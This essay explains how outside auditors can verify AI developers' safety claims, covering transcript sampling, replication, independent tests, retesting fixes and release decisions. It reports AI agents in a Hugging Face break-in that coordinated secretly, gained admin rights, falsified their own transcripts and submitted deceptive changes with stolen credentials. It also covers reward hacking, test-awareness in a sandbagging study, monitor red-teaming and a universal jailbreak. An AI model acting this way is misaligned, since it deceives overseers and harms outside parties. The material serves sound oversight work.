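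Reward hacking can inflate a result substantially. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. METR's first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without them. METR was re-scoring its own test, but an auditor could do the same with a developer's. Publishing both numbers helps because people can disagree about what counts as cheating.

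Re-scoring can't fix a flawed test design or reveal a run that is missing from the list. It also depends on the transcripts being accurate.

### How many transcripts to read

Suppose the company's software scored 5% of the transcripts wrongly. A transcript picked at random then has a 95% chance of being one that the software scored correctly. If the auditor reads 60 random transcripts, the chance that the sample contains none of the mistakes is

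0.95^60 ≈ 0.046, or about 4.6%.

An auditor who finds no mistakes in 60 transcripts can therefore be fairly confident that the software got fewer than one in twenty wrong. (With only 400 transcripts in total, the chance of missing all the mistakes is a little lower, about 3.6%.)

An error rate of one in twenty may still be too high. In the password case, 5% of the transcripts is 20 runs. If the software overlooked misuse in all 20, the true count is 32 instead of 12, and the misuse rate is 8% instead of 3%. Smaller error rates are much harder to detect. If the software scored 1% of transcripts wrongly, a sample of 60 would contain none of the mistakes more than half the time. In a large set of transcripts, the auditor would need to read about 300 to bring the chance of missing them all below 5%.

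The calculation also assumes the auditor recognises every mistake. An auditor who recognises only half of them is in effect looking for an error rate of 2.5%, and will find no mistakes in 60 transcripts about 22% of the time.

None of this works if the company picks the sample. A company that knows where the mistakes are can choose 60 of the 380 correctly scored transcripts, and the auditor will find nothing however carefully they read. Even an honest employee asked for typical examples will probably choose clear ones, and software makes most of its mistakes on confusing ones. So the company should finalize a numbered list of all runs before the auditor draws numbers from it. The auditor can compare the length of the list with another record, such as the server logs, to see whether runs are missing.

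### Six days with the Hugging Face records

METR and Redwood, for example, worked from raw records to investigate the Hugging Face attack. On July 29, 2026, they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour.

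The day before, METR had published a proposal for investigations of this kind. A full investigation might take weeks or months, and investigators would need to run the models involved, see complete transcripts or test environments, and interview staff, as The Decoder reported. In this case, METR spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and eventually received most of the relevant records, but it couldn't query the main model, an internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR therefore couldn't rerun the situation with small changes to see which ones mattered. The agreement also excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

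For the first two visits, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This was a reasonable way to find the attackers quickly, but it couldn't show how typical they were. METR raised this problem in its draft. OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a much simpler search for agents that had used an improvised message board to coordinate. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

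METR then checked whether the new set was complete, using a separate copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. It drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. From this, it concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, it estimated that it had seen a bit over 90% of what the agents did there.

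This check applies the sampling calculation and is a good way to test a set of records that somebody else selected. If agents outside the set had written one message in twenty, 100 random messages would have included none of theirs only about 0.6% of the time. The check relies on the copy of the board, which also came from OpenAI. By July 19, some agents had gained administrator rights on the system that hosted the board, so they could have deleted messages before OpenAI made the copy on July 20. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had materially altered the copy, but couldn't rule it out.

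### False entries and unreliable readers

The agents had also experimented with falsifying their own transcripts. They found a way to run a different command from the one the transcript recorded. In one trial, the transcript recorded a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output it showed was "SPOOFTEST".

METR's software found successful falsification in 96 transcripts, roughly 7% of those it examined. All the cases it found were small, obvious experiments. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the software missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. A skilful falsification might also leave no trace. METR argued that agents capable of this would probably have left some half-successful attempts behind, and METR found none. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't rule out a method that worked well the first time.

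When transcripts may be false, an auditor needs to check them against a second record that the model couldn't write to. Reading more transcripts doesn't help, because those may be false too. METR couldn't directly access the data on OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request it. It did get exact times for 20 of the agents' actions and used them to check its reconstruction of the timeline.

The transcripts were also difficult to check because many ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A person reading at an ordinary speed would need about 150 hours to read a transcript of three million tokens. METR gave most of the reading to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Staff checked what they could, but the agents' reports were often hard to follow too.

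GPT-5.6 Sol was a poor choice of AI reader because about 5% of the agents in the incident had run on it. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The first AI reader didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second AI reader, which suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. One reason it gave was that the other agents on the message board had approved the behaviour.

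The AI readers also made more ordinary mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR noticed no deliberate lies but wasn't confident that it would have detected them. It also says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help, which is surely right. Having another developer's model reread a random portion of the transcripts would be a partial remedy, though OpenAI might object to sending them to a competitor.

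### Whether the investigation was independent

Some critics refused to call the investigation independent in any sense, because OpenAI controlled its scope, its text and whether METR would be invited back. Others objected to the dates it covered, which excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the message boards that, according to OpenAI, agents had used in training since May. These critics thought METR should have insisted on getting the missing records or withdrawn.

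The critics' description of the terms is hard to dispute, and METR disclosed nearly all of what they describe. The return visits also support the critics, because without OpenAI's invitations METR would have had to publish from 285 transcripts that the company had selected, or not publish at all.

The findings go beyond what OpenAI told the investigators. METR tested whether the transcripts were complete and described how its own tools had failed. It also disclosed that it hadn't seen OpenAI's separate report on the incident before publication, and that confirming that report's claims was outside the agreement. OpenAI said the transcripts were unredacted, and METR noticed no sign of redaction. If METR had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's account.

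The findings are therefore fairly good evidence of how the agents behaved in a particular week, but they provide no evidence that OpenAI has told the public everything important about the incident.

### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

METR has better terms for its next inquiry of this kind. On September 9, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had engaged METR to investigate the four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems. The first agreement lasts eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR was to receive transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

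METR doesn't seem to have reported on the inquiry yet. Its list of updates had nothing about it as of November 23. The list is incomplete, since it also omits the August report on Hugging Face, but news coverage doesn't mention any findings either.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that it is separate from the inquiry into the incidents. It is easy to mistake for the missing report because it came out on November 5, about eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and also draws on extensive access to the company. According to its redaction summary, METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The missing report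 may be redacted in a similar way.

The inquiry can check Anthropic's widened search of 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. Anthropic reports that the search found all four known incidents again.

Finding the four known incidents again is a sensible test of the search, but a small one. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The search's designers also knew what those four looked like. METR could learn more by checking a random sample of the hundreds of millions of transcripts that the first scan didn't flag, or by planting invented incidents among them to see how many Claude finds.

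### Running the same test again

To replicate the password test, the auditor needs the checkpoint the company tested, the simulated network, the exact instructions, the scoring code, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. The auditor runs the test without the company's staff, compares the results and looks for the cause of any large difference. If running the test 400 times is too expensive, the auditor can focus on results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a limit. The Forum says this is the more common approach.

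Replication can reveal errors in how the company ran the test. For example, an auditor who sets up the networks from the written description would notice that half of the company's networks contained no password. According to the Frontier Model Forum, replication can also show that a small change in wording alters the result or that the scoring favours certain answers.

Two correct sets of runs will rarely give exactly the same number. Suppose the auditor finds 20 cases of misuse in 400 runs, compared with the company's 12. If the true rate is 4%, two sets of 400 runs will differ by eight or more cases roughly one time in six by chance, so the auditor should do more runs before accusing anyone. It also helps if the auditor and the company agree beforehand how large a difference would count as a failure to replicate.

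The company can make replication difficult without refusing to allow it. The Forum concedes that assessors often struggle to get a near-identical version of the model and complete documentation, and that some tests depend on techniques or equipment a company won't share. In these cases, a cryptographic proof could in principle show that the company ran the test as stated.

Neither a proof nor a successful replication shows that the test was any good. If a badly built test gave 3% the first time, it will give about 3% again, and the figure will be no more informative. Replication also can't show whether the company ran a harsher test and didn't report it.

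### Building a different test

An auditor who builds a new test chooses the tasks, the scoring and the conditions. For the password case, the test might be set in a simulated hospital where the model finds a colleague's open session instead of a password, with the ban clearly stated in its instructions. The auditor needs access to a representative version of the model, preferably including its written reasoning, and enough time to design and debug the tasks. For claims about dangerous abilities, a version with fewer safeguards also helps.

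The Forum calls this open-ended assessment and treats attacks on a model's safeguards as a separate category, adversarial testing. With either method, outsiders can find problems the company never thought to look for.

According to OpenAI's guidance, the auditor should start with the claim being tested. To measure a model's best performance, the auditor should give it the best tools and a generous budget. To compare models, the auditor should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. A test of safeguards should simulate the kind of attacker that the company says it can stop, because an amateur's failure to get past them is little evidence that an expert would fail too.

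The result can depend considerably on the harness, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its progress and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model didn't lose track of it. The token budget also matters. In AISI's tests on simulated networks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. An auditor who stops at 100 million tokens should state that limit with the result, because an attacker who can afford more might get further.

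The main weakness of an outsider's own test is that the model may fail because the auditor used poor tools, not because it reached the limit of its ability. OpenAI tries to reduce this problem by advising evaluators on how to get the best out of its models and asking them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding tool. Both steps are reasonable and probably make the results more accurate. But they also give the developer a say in how outsiders test its models, so an auditor should try at least one harness that the developer didn't suggest.

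Even tests that outsiders run themselves often use some of the company's material. With help from Codex, AISI's experts built a single attack that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden cyber content for every malicious request they tried, but the requests came from OpenAI. The result clearly shows that the safeguards could fail. A failed attack would have been weaker evidence that the safeguards work, because OpenAI had chosen the requests.

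A new test also can't stop a model from suspecting that it is being tested. In one test, Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores could lead developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still scored 99.6% or more, so it didn't seem to be sandbagging. But in 52% of those runs, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none in the control runs. Apollo's test can't show what the model would do without that suspicion.

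If the auditor's hospital test finds misuse in 9% of runs and the company's test found 3%, both figures may be accurate, because the tests put the model in different situations. The auditor would have to replicate the company's test or re-score its transcripts to know whether 3% was correct. But the 9% result shows that the company shouldn't have presented 3% as the general rate at which its model misuses access.

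## Checking that a reported problem has been fixed

By the time an auditor confirms that a model misused a password in 3% of runs, the company will often say it has already fixed the problem. In the invented system card, the company reports that the rate fell to 0.25% after more training and a new monitor. Confirming the 3% rate does not confirm the 0.25% rate, because the later figure is for the retrained model with the new monitor in place.

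### The summer pilot at OpenAI

From July 21 to August 11, 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. They could read internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff. They found several new weaknesses in the system and described them to OpenAI in a 61-page report.

METR published its post, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, on October 22, ten weeks after the testing ended. By then, OpenAI had told both groups that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it had in live use. The Straits Times reported that the two groups relayed this and said they had not verified the fixes.

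There's no particular reason to think OpenAI was lying, since it had a detailed description of each weakness and a strong incentive to act before the post appeared. But a patch made in good faith can block the exact route a tester demonstrated and leave a similar one open, and the engineers who wrote the patch are in a poor position to notice.

OpenAI's statement also covers only production safeguards, so readers can't learn from it whether the testers found weaknesses in other parts of the system, or what happened to any they found. METR and Redwood tested the system as it stood on or before July 21, while OpenAI was still expanding it, so the system running in October probably included parts that neither group had examined.

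An unfixed weakness in a monitor is worse than one in most other software, because the company relies on the monitor to detect other problems. METR argued in another October post that AI systems could start covering up evidence of misbehaviour, and that companies should treat the tools for observing these systems as security-critical infrastructure.

The public can't follow up on any of this from the broad summary that METR and Redwood published. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which cites CNBC, the two groups intended the pilot to show what deep access for outsiders could look like, not to make OpenAI's monitoring fully transparent. That is a fair aim for a pilot, but it means the summary can't serve as evidence that the safeguard now works.

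METR had better reporting terms in other projects involving OpenAI than in the pilot, whose terms did not allow a redaction summary statement. METR's joint report on four developers, including OpenAI, and its report on the Hugging Face attack both had one. But the Hugging Face agreement excluded OpenAI's remediation. So METR had people inside OpenAI for two separate projects that summer and did not verify any fixes in either.

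Short visits are part of the reason some fixes go unchecked. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Checking fixes usually takes a second visit, because the company first has to write, test and install them everywhere.

### Recording the failure and the fix

On a second visit, the auditor would repeat the original test, try new variants the developer hasn't seen, check whether the fix caused problems elsewhere, and confirm that it is in the version people use. Preparation for this visit would start with a record of the original failure and a dated description of the fix.

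In the password case, the record contains everything needed to rerun the test, plus all 400 transcripts. The auditor should reproduce the failure on the old checkpoint before testing the new one. If the old model no longer fails, something in the test has changed, and a clean result for the new model doesn't show that the problem was fixed.

The company therefore has to keep the old version usable. It may have good security reasons not to, as when OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model from the Hugging Face attack, but then nobody can compare the old version with the new one.

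The description of the fix should cover each part separately. In the invented case, the company retrained the model and added a monitor, but measured only their combined effect. Suppose the auditor tests each one alone. Without the monitor, the retrained model misuses the password in 9 of 400 runs. With the monitor, the old model misuses it without being caught in 1 of 400. The monitor then accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and the retraining may have achieved nothing, since the difference between 9 and the original 12 could easily be due to chance. This matters a great deal if the company later runs the model without the monitor.

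The auditor can use the date of the fix to separate records made before it from those made after, and to determine whether the company released the model before fixing it.

A record of how a company responded to advice can be useful even if the company doesn't publish the details. In its documents on gpt-oss, OpenAI noted which advice it had adopted and why it had declined the rest, which at least gave outsiders a list to check against.

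### Repeating the test, then changing it

Auditors should repeat the original test first because it is the only like-for-like comparison available. It also takes fairly few runs. If the model still misused the password 3% of the time, the chance of seeing no misuse in 100 runs would be 0.97^100, or just under 5%, so 100 runs without misuse are decent evidence that something has improved.

Passing the original test is poor evidence that the problem has been fixed, because the company knew the test when it designed the fix. The auditor needs new variants, written without the company's involvement and run after the company has stopped changing the model. If the original test involved a password in a log file and a ban on using a certain machine, a variant might put an access token in a chat message, ban the use of a folder instead, or add a tight deadline. Changing one feature at a time makes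 it easier to see what triggers a failure, and the auditor can then test combinations of changes.

Once the company has read the transcripts of a failed retest, it can train on the new variants too. An auditor who expects several rounds of retesting should hold some variants back and show the company only the overall result until the last round ends.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what a developer can do on its own. During limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks, staff saw failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new evaluations from what it had learned, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring that follows a whole run, and gave users more visibility and control.

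This is a sensible order, and pausing access was right. But OpenAI built both the fix and the new tests, and it based the tests on failures it had already seen. Good scores would mainly show that those failures had become rarer. OpenAI had already missed them once, which is a reason to have someone else look for the next ones.

### What 300 clean runs can establish

Suppose the auditor runs 300 independent retests and sees no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^300. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

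(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

A perfect retest result is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 1%, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a million similar attempts. The real number could be far lower, or even zero, but the retest can't show that.

Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives the approximate limit. To lower it to one in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. That may be feasible for a short automated test, but not for one in which an agent works for hours and a person has to read the result.

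The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If the auditor wrote ten scenarios and ran each 30 times, there are 300 runs but only ten situations, and whether the model fails may depend almost entirely on the situation. In the worst case, the auditor has effectively made only ten observations, and using 10 instead of 300 in the formula gives a limit of about 26%. The model could then still fail every time in up to about a quarter of comparable situations. For this purpose, running 300 different scenarios once each is much better than running ten scenarios 30 times each.

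Training on the known cases makes even the 1% limit too favourable. The formula applies only to the kind of attempt the auditor sampled, and training lowers the failure rate most on cases like those in the training data. If the retests resemble those cases, the auditor is testing the kind of case where failures are now rarest.

To put invented numbers on this, say that the retrained model misuses a password in 0.1% of cases resembling its training examples and in 3% of unfamiliar ones. All 300 retests are of the familiar kind, so the chance of a clean result is about 74%. In actual use, however, only a fifth of the situations are familiar. The overall failure rate is then

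0.2 × 0.1% + 0.8 × 3% = 2.42%

That comes to about 24,000 failures in a million attempts, more than twice the supposed upper limit. The arithmetic is correct, but the reader applied the auditor's limit to a different population from the one it was calculated for.

If a company tests several attempted fixes, one may pass by chance. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If the company tests ten versions with that failure rate, there is a roughly 40% chance that at least one passes, and the company will report that version. The auditor should therefore ask how many versions the company tested before one passed, and run the final retest on new cases.

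### Looking for damage elsewhere

A model that refuses to use any password will pass every misuse test, but it won't log in for a systems administrator who has given it permission. The auditor can catch this by mixing in tasks where using the password is allowed and comparing how the old and new versions perform on them. If success on those tasks falls from 92% to 71%, the fix has made the model worse at legitimate work.

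Monitors can also stop legitimate runs. A monitor that wrongly stops 2% of 10,000 daily runs interrupts people 200 times a day. Staff will ask for exceptions, and the monitor no longer works wherever one is granted.

Training can teach a model to leave plans to misbehave out of its written reasoning. An auditor should therefore compare the model's reasoning with its actions, both before and after the fix, especially in runs where it still misbehaves.

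After OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded models' chain of thought (their written reasoning) during reinforcement learning, it examined whether this had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assessed OpenAI's evidence that it had not, and mostly agreed with the company's analysis. Like any review of a company's own results, this can't replace new tests on the affected models.

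### Checking the version in use, and coming back

A fix can pass every retest and still be missing from some of the places where people use the model. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were in service for months before they covered the platforms its contractors used. In the password case, the auditor should check that the tested checkpoint has the same identifier as the one the company runs. The auditor should then try to set off the monitor with a harmless run using an unfamiliar password in the public app, the developer interface, the internal coding agents and the contractors' tools. If no alarm follows in one of these places, the monitor isn't working there.

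The list of places shouldn't come only from the team that installed the monitor, because that team will leave out any it forgot. Billing records or logs of computing use are a better starting point.

Even a fix that works everywhere today may not last. The company might train its next model from an earlier checkpoint that never had the extra training, or give the model new tools that the monitor can't track. The auditor should test the fix again after any such change, and otherwise at fixed intervals.

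Outside reviewers do sometimes return to review a company's later written reports. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in May, and the same section of the August edition in November. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic report and then took on the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August one, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

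METR's employee-level access at Anthropic should also make it easier to recheck a fix. NDTV reported that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what was redacted. But these terms don't apply to every evaluator. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish, even if they find that a fix has failed.

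### What a redacted report makes impossible

Someone who has only the redacted report can do very little of this, even when the model is available to the public.

| Step | What an outsider can do with only a redacted report |
|---|---|
| Record the original failure | Impossible if the company removed the instructions or the test environment |
| Get a description of the fix and its date | Possible if the company left them in, but the outsider can't check them |
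| Repeat the original test | Impossible without the removed details |
| Test new variants | Possible on a public model, but the outsider can't tell which variants resemble the training examples |
| Look for damage elsewhere | Partly possible, if the company still offers the old version for comparison |
| Confirm that the fix is in use | Impossible for internal use, and mostly guesswork for public products |
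| Return later | Possible only for whatever the outsider could test before |

Outsiders can't test an internal safeguard such as OpenAI's monitoring system because they have no access to it. An unredacted report would let readers understand the weaknesses, but they would still need the company to give them access.

A company can usually publish details of a retest without explaining how the weakness worked. These include the date of the fix, who retested it, how many runs they did, whether they used new variants and how many failures they saw. If it publishes none of this and says only that it has "addressed" the problem, readers should assume that nobody outside the company has checked.

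### Testing and fixing in turns

Government testers worked with OpenAI on fixes a year before the pilot. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes two collaborations that went quite differently.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and later tested the released version. In July 2025 it found two security weaknesses and reported them immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention CAISI trying its attack again after the fix. A retest would have taken little effort. The attack had worked about half the time, so ten failures in a row would have been strong evidence that OpenAI had blocked it.

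Fixing a problem within one business day is fast, and speed is what users need most when a product already in use has a serious weakness. But speed doesn't show how good the repair is, and if anything, a fix written in a day should be checked more closely later.

The UK's AISI tested safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from May 2025 through their launches in July and August. In each round, AISI probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI tested again. The two teams met about once a week. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to engineering changes, corrections to how OpenAI enforced its policies, and extra training for the classifiers that detect dangerous content.

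OpenAI and AISI each did some of the retesting. OpenAI tested its monitoring against attacks that AISI had already found. This is a good way to check that old weaknesses haven't returned, but it doesn't show whether the monitoring catches new attacks. AISI kept looking for new attacks on the strengthened system, which is a harder test that the 2026 pilot lacked.

OpenAI gave AISI unusual access for this work, sharing the monitoring models' reasoning, providing models with some guardrails removed, and building special configurations for its tests. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so AISI could keep trying where an ordinary attacker might have lost access.

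OpenAI reports that AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, developing an attack that worked across many forbidden requests and evaded the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI infers that a real attacker would probably be noticed and banned. That's plausible, but it depends on how quickly the bans come, which AISI couldn't observe because the banning system was off. The safeguards could also still be beaten. A realistic fix for safeguards against determined attackers makes success slower, more difficult and easier to detect.

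AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that AISI had in-depth access, including to non-public tools and safeguard details, and refers readers to the companies' posts for further details. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) does the same for CAISI. Neither government body's statement contains retest results. AISI and CAISI would presumably have objected to an account they knew to be false, so their endorsement is some evidence that the companies' accounts are accurate, but the public evidence that the fixes worked still comes from the companies that made them.

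Testers who work closely with the engineers for months, discussing each repair every week, come to know the system well but may start to share the engineers' assumptions about it. After a collaboration like AISI's, it would be worth bringing in someone new for the last round.

### The rule for card payments

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, version 4.0.1 (2024), applies to companies that handle payment cards through their contracts with banks and card networks. It requires them to commission penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into their systems, at least once a year and after any significant change. The companies must correct exploitable weaknesses according to the risk, then repeat the testing to verify the corrections. They must keep the results of the tests and repairs for at least 12 months.

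An approved outside vendor also has to scan the company's internet-facing systems at least every three months, and rescan them as needed to confirm that the company has resolved the problems the vendor found.

Under a rule like this, OpenAI's patches would not have counted as finished until somebody had repeated the tests. This would not have required METR, Redwood or any other outsider, because the card standard accepts qualified internal staff for penetration tests as long as they are organisationally independent of the people responsible for the system. OpenAI may well have done something similar in private.

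To suit AI models, the card rules would also need to specify how many runs the tester must do and require test cases that the developer hasn't seen. Many weaknesses in a payment system are either present or absent, so one careful repeat of the test can show whether a fix worked. But a model that misbehaves in 1% of runs will pass a single repeat 99 times out of 100.

An auditor can ask for this without waiting for a standard. The contract can require the company to reopen access within, say, 60 days of reporting a fix, for long enough to run 300 new scenarios. It can also allow the auditor to publish whether the problem came back. If the company refuses, the auditor can still report, as METR and Redwood did, that the company says it has fixed the problem and that nobody outside the company has verified the fix.

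## Checking the decision to release or withhold a model

Suppose the auditor in the password case has confirmed that the model misused the password in 3% of runs, that it did so in 1 in 400 runs (0.25%) on the retest, and that the monitor runs wherever the model does. The company still may not have based its decision on any of this. The chief executive might have approved the release two days before staff finished the retest. Or the executives might have had the retest result and made an exception to a rule that required a rate below 0.1%.

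Companies don't claim to decide whether to release a model on test results alone. When OpenAI opened a web page for its safety results in 2025, it described the tests as "one part of our decision making about model safety and deployment", NBC Los Angeles reported. An auditor has to look at the company's paperwork to find out what the other parts were.

### What belongs in a release file

The auditor should ask for a single file containing the rule in force on the day of the decision, the evidence the executives saw, any dissent and exceptions, the conditions the executives attached, and a record of which version the company tested and which it released. Few companies will keep all this in one file, so the contract should require it.

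Auditors have to check a decision against the rule as it was worded on the day of the decision, because companies rewrite their rules. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" people trying to make them. By August 2026 it covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, the company says its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one.

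The new wording may still be better, since "significantly help" could cover almost anything. thezvi considers substitution for experts a reasonable main scenario, though he worries about ignoring other routes to a weapon. He also expects any leading developer whose model technically crosses a line, in a way that looks harmless, to change the line or find a way around it. An auditor can test that suspicion by checking whether the company changed its threshold before or after the model's first test. A change made the week after testing is much harder to defend than one made before it.

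To check the evidence, the auditor needs the memo and attachments as the executives received them. The published system card isn't a substitute, because it may contain later corrections. In the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the executive summary originally described the alignment risk as "low", while the section it summarised rated it "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on June 25, 2026, and recorded the change in a changelog. The mismatch was probably a slip, but an auditor would want to know which rating the executives had read.

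Dissent is harder to find. If the file contains no objections, there may have been none, or nobody may have written them down, so the auditor will have to look through messages and talk to staff. Exceptions should also be in writing, with a reason and the name of whoever granted them.

Conditions on a release are easily forgotten. "Release with monitoring" means little unless somebody is responsible for the monitor, checks it by a set date, and has the authority to withdraw the model if the monitor isn't working.

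### The version tested and the version released

OpenAI's 2024 model o1 shows why the auditor needs the record of versions. OpenAI drew criticism online for not running some safety tests on the final version. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told CNBC that the company had run its preparedness evaluations, the tests for the most severe dangers, on near-final versions. He said the later changes were minor and wouldn't have caused a significant jump in intelligence or reasoning, so they didn't require more tests. He conceded that OpenAI could have explained the difference more clearly.

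Heidecke may have been right about o1, and repeating every test after every small change would be very expensive. But his argument covers only what the model can do. A short round of late training could change how often a model refuses requests, or what it does with a password it finds, without making it more capable. An auditor should therefore ask for a list of the changes between the two versions and repeat a few of the cheaper tests on the final one.

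Auditors also can't identify the model behind a product from its name alone. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, with extra safeguards, and it refused some test prompts or passed them to the less capable Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model they were getting. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%, so a score would have reflected Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. Technical tests of model identity can help if the company cooperates.

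### A rating that rested on 16 people

METR's review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is the most detailed public check of the reasoning behind such a judgement. The section covers automated research and development. Anthropic worries that AI could speed up technical fields so much that it upsets the balance of power between countries, or that models with dangerous goals could do the research themselves and escape human control. The company rated the risk of such a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or any of its less capable models as "very low".

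Anthropic argues in a few steps that the risk is low for now. It judges that Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research in the fields that matter and isn't very close to being able to. It uses AI research as an early proxy for the other fields because that is the field it understands best. A few pages later, it calls the risk very low.

It was difficult to show that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research, because many of the tests had become too easy for it. Anthropic reports that the model reached or came close to the maximum score on most tasks in one internal suite. On another suite it scored 0.613, so that test could no longer rule out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Anthropic had set the limit for ruling this out at 0.6.

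That left the survey of 16 staff as the main evidence. They said the model couldn't manage ambiguous tasks lasting a week and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They also estimated that it made them 30% to 700% more productive, with a median of 100%. Some of their experience was with earlier checkpoints, so this evidence has the same gap as o1's tests.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises the survey. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have been the same whether all 16 respondents privately put the chance at 45% or at 1%. METR suggests adding an option for less than 1%, or letting respondents write in any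 percentage.

The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey's title included ASL-4, a stricter level of safeguards, and staff read in the opening line that their answers were a main input on whether the model had reached that level. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR rated these issues and the small sample as minor. It was more concerned about whether staff can accurately judge how AI affects their work, because its own randomised trials of AI tools had made it sceptical that they can.

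Even a perfect survey wouldn't have completed the argument. METR points out that AI doesn't need to automate research fully to be dangerous in this way. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction, progress could still accelerate enormously. METR also wanted an explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other fields, such as weapons research. It thought this likely but lacked the expertise in biology and cybersecurity to investigate it. METR recorded that it was "uncertain" whether the model's limits were enough to call the risk low.

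### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the case for it

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would likely have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research. METR had used a similar argument about public use in its March review of the sabotage report.

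This is a good way to estimate the risk from Opus 4.6, but the months of public use don't help someone check the decision to release it, because Anthropic didn't have that evidence when it decided. METR's agreement is evidence that the model was safe in this respect, but not that Anthropic had adequate grounds for thinking so in February, and METR doesn't claim that it is.

Anthropic may have had better grounds than it published. It privately gave METR details of how staff used the model, results on a capability index and examples of the model's mistakes. METR considered this meaningful evidence of lower risk, but not enough without outside evidence. An auditor of the decision would have to find out whether and when the executives had seen the same material. The February report does not include this information, because Anthropic left its account of key decisions to future editions. Anthropic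 concluded only that its development and deployment to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test".

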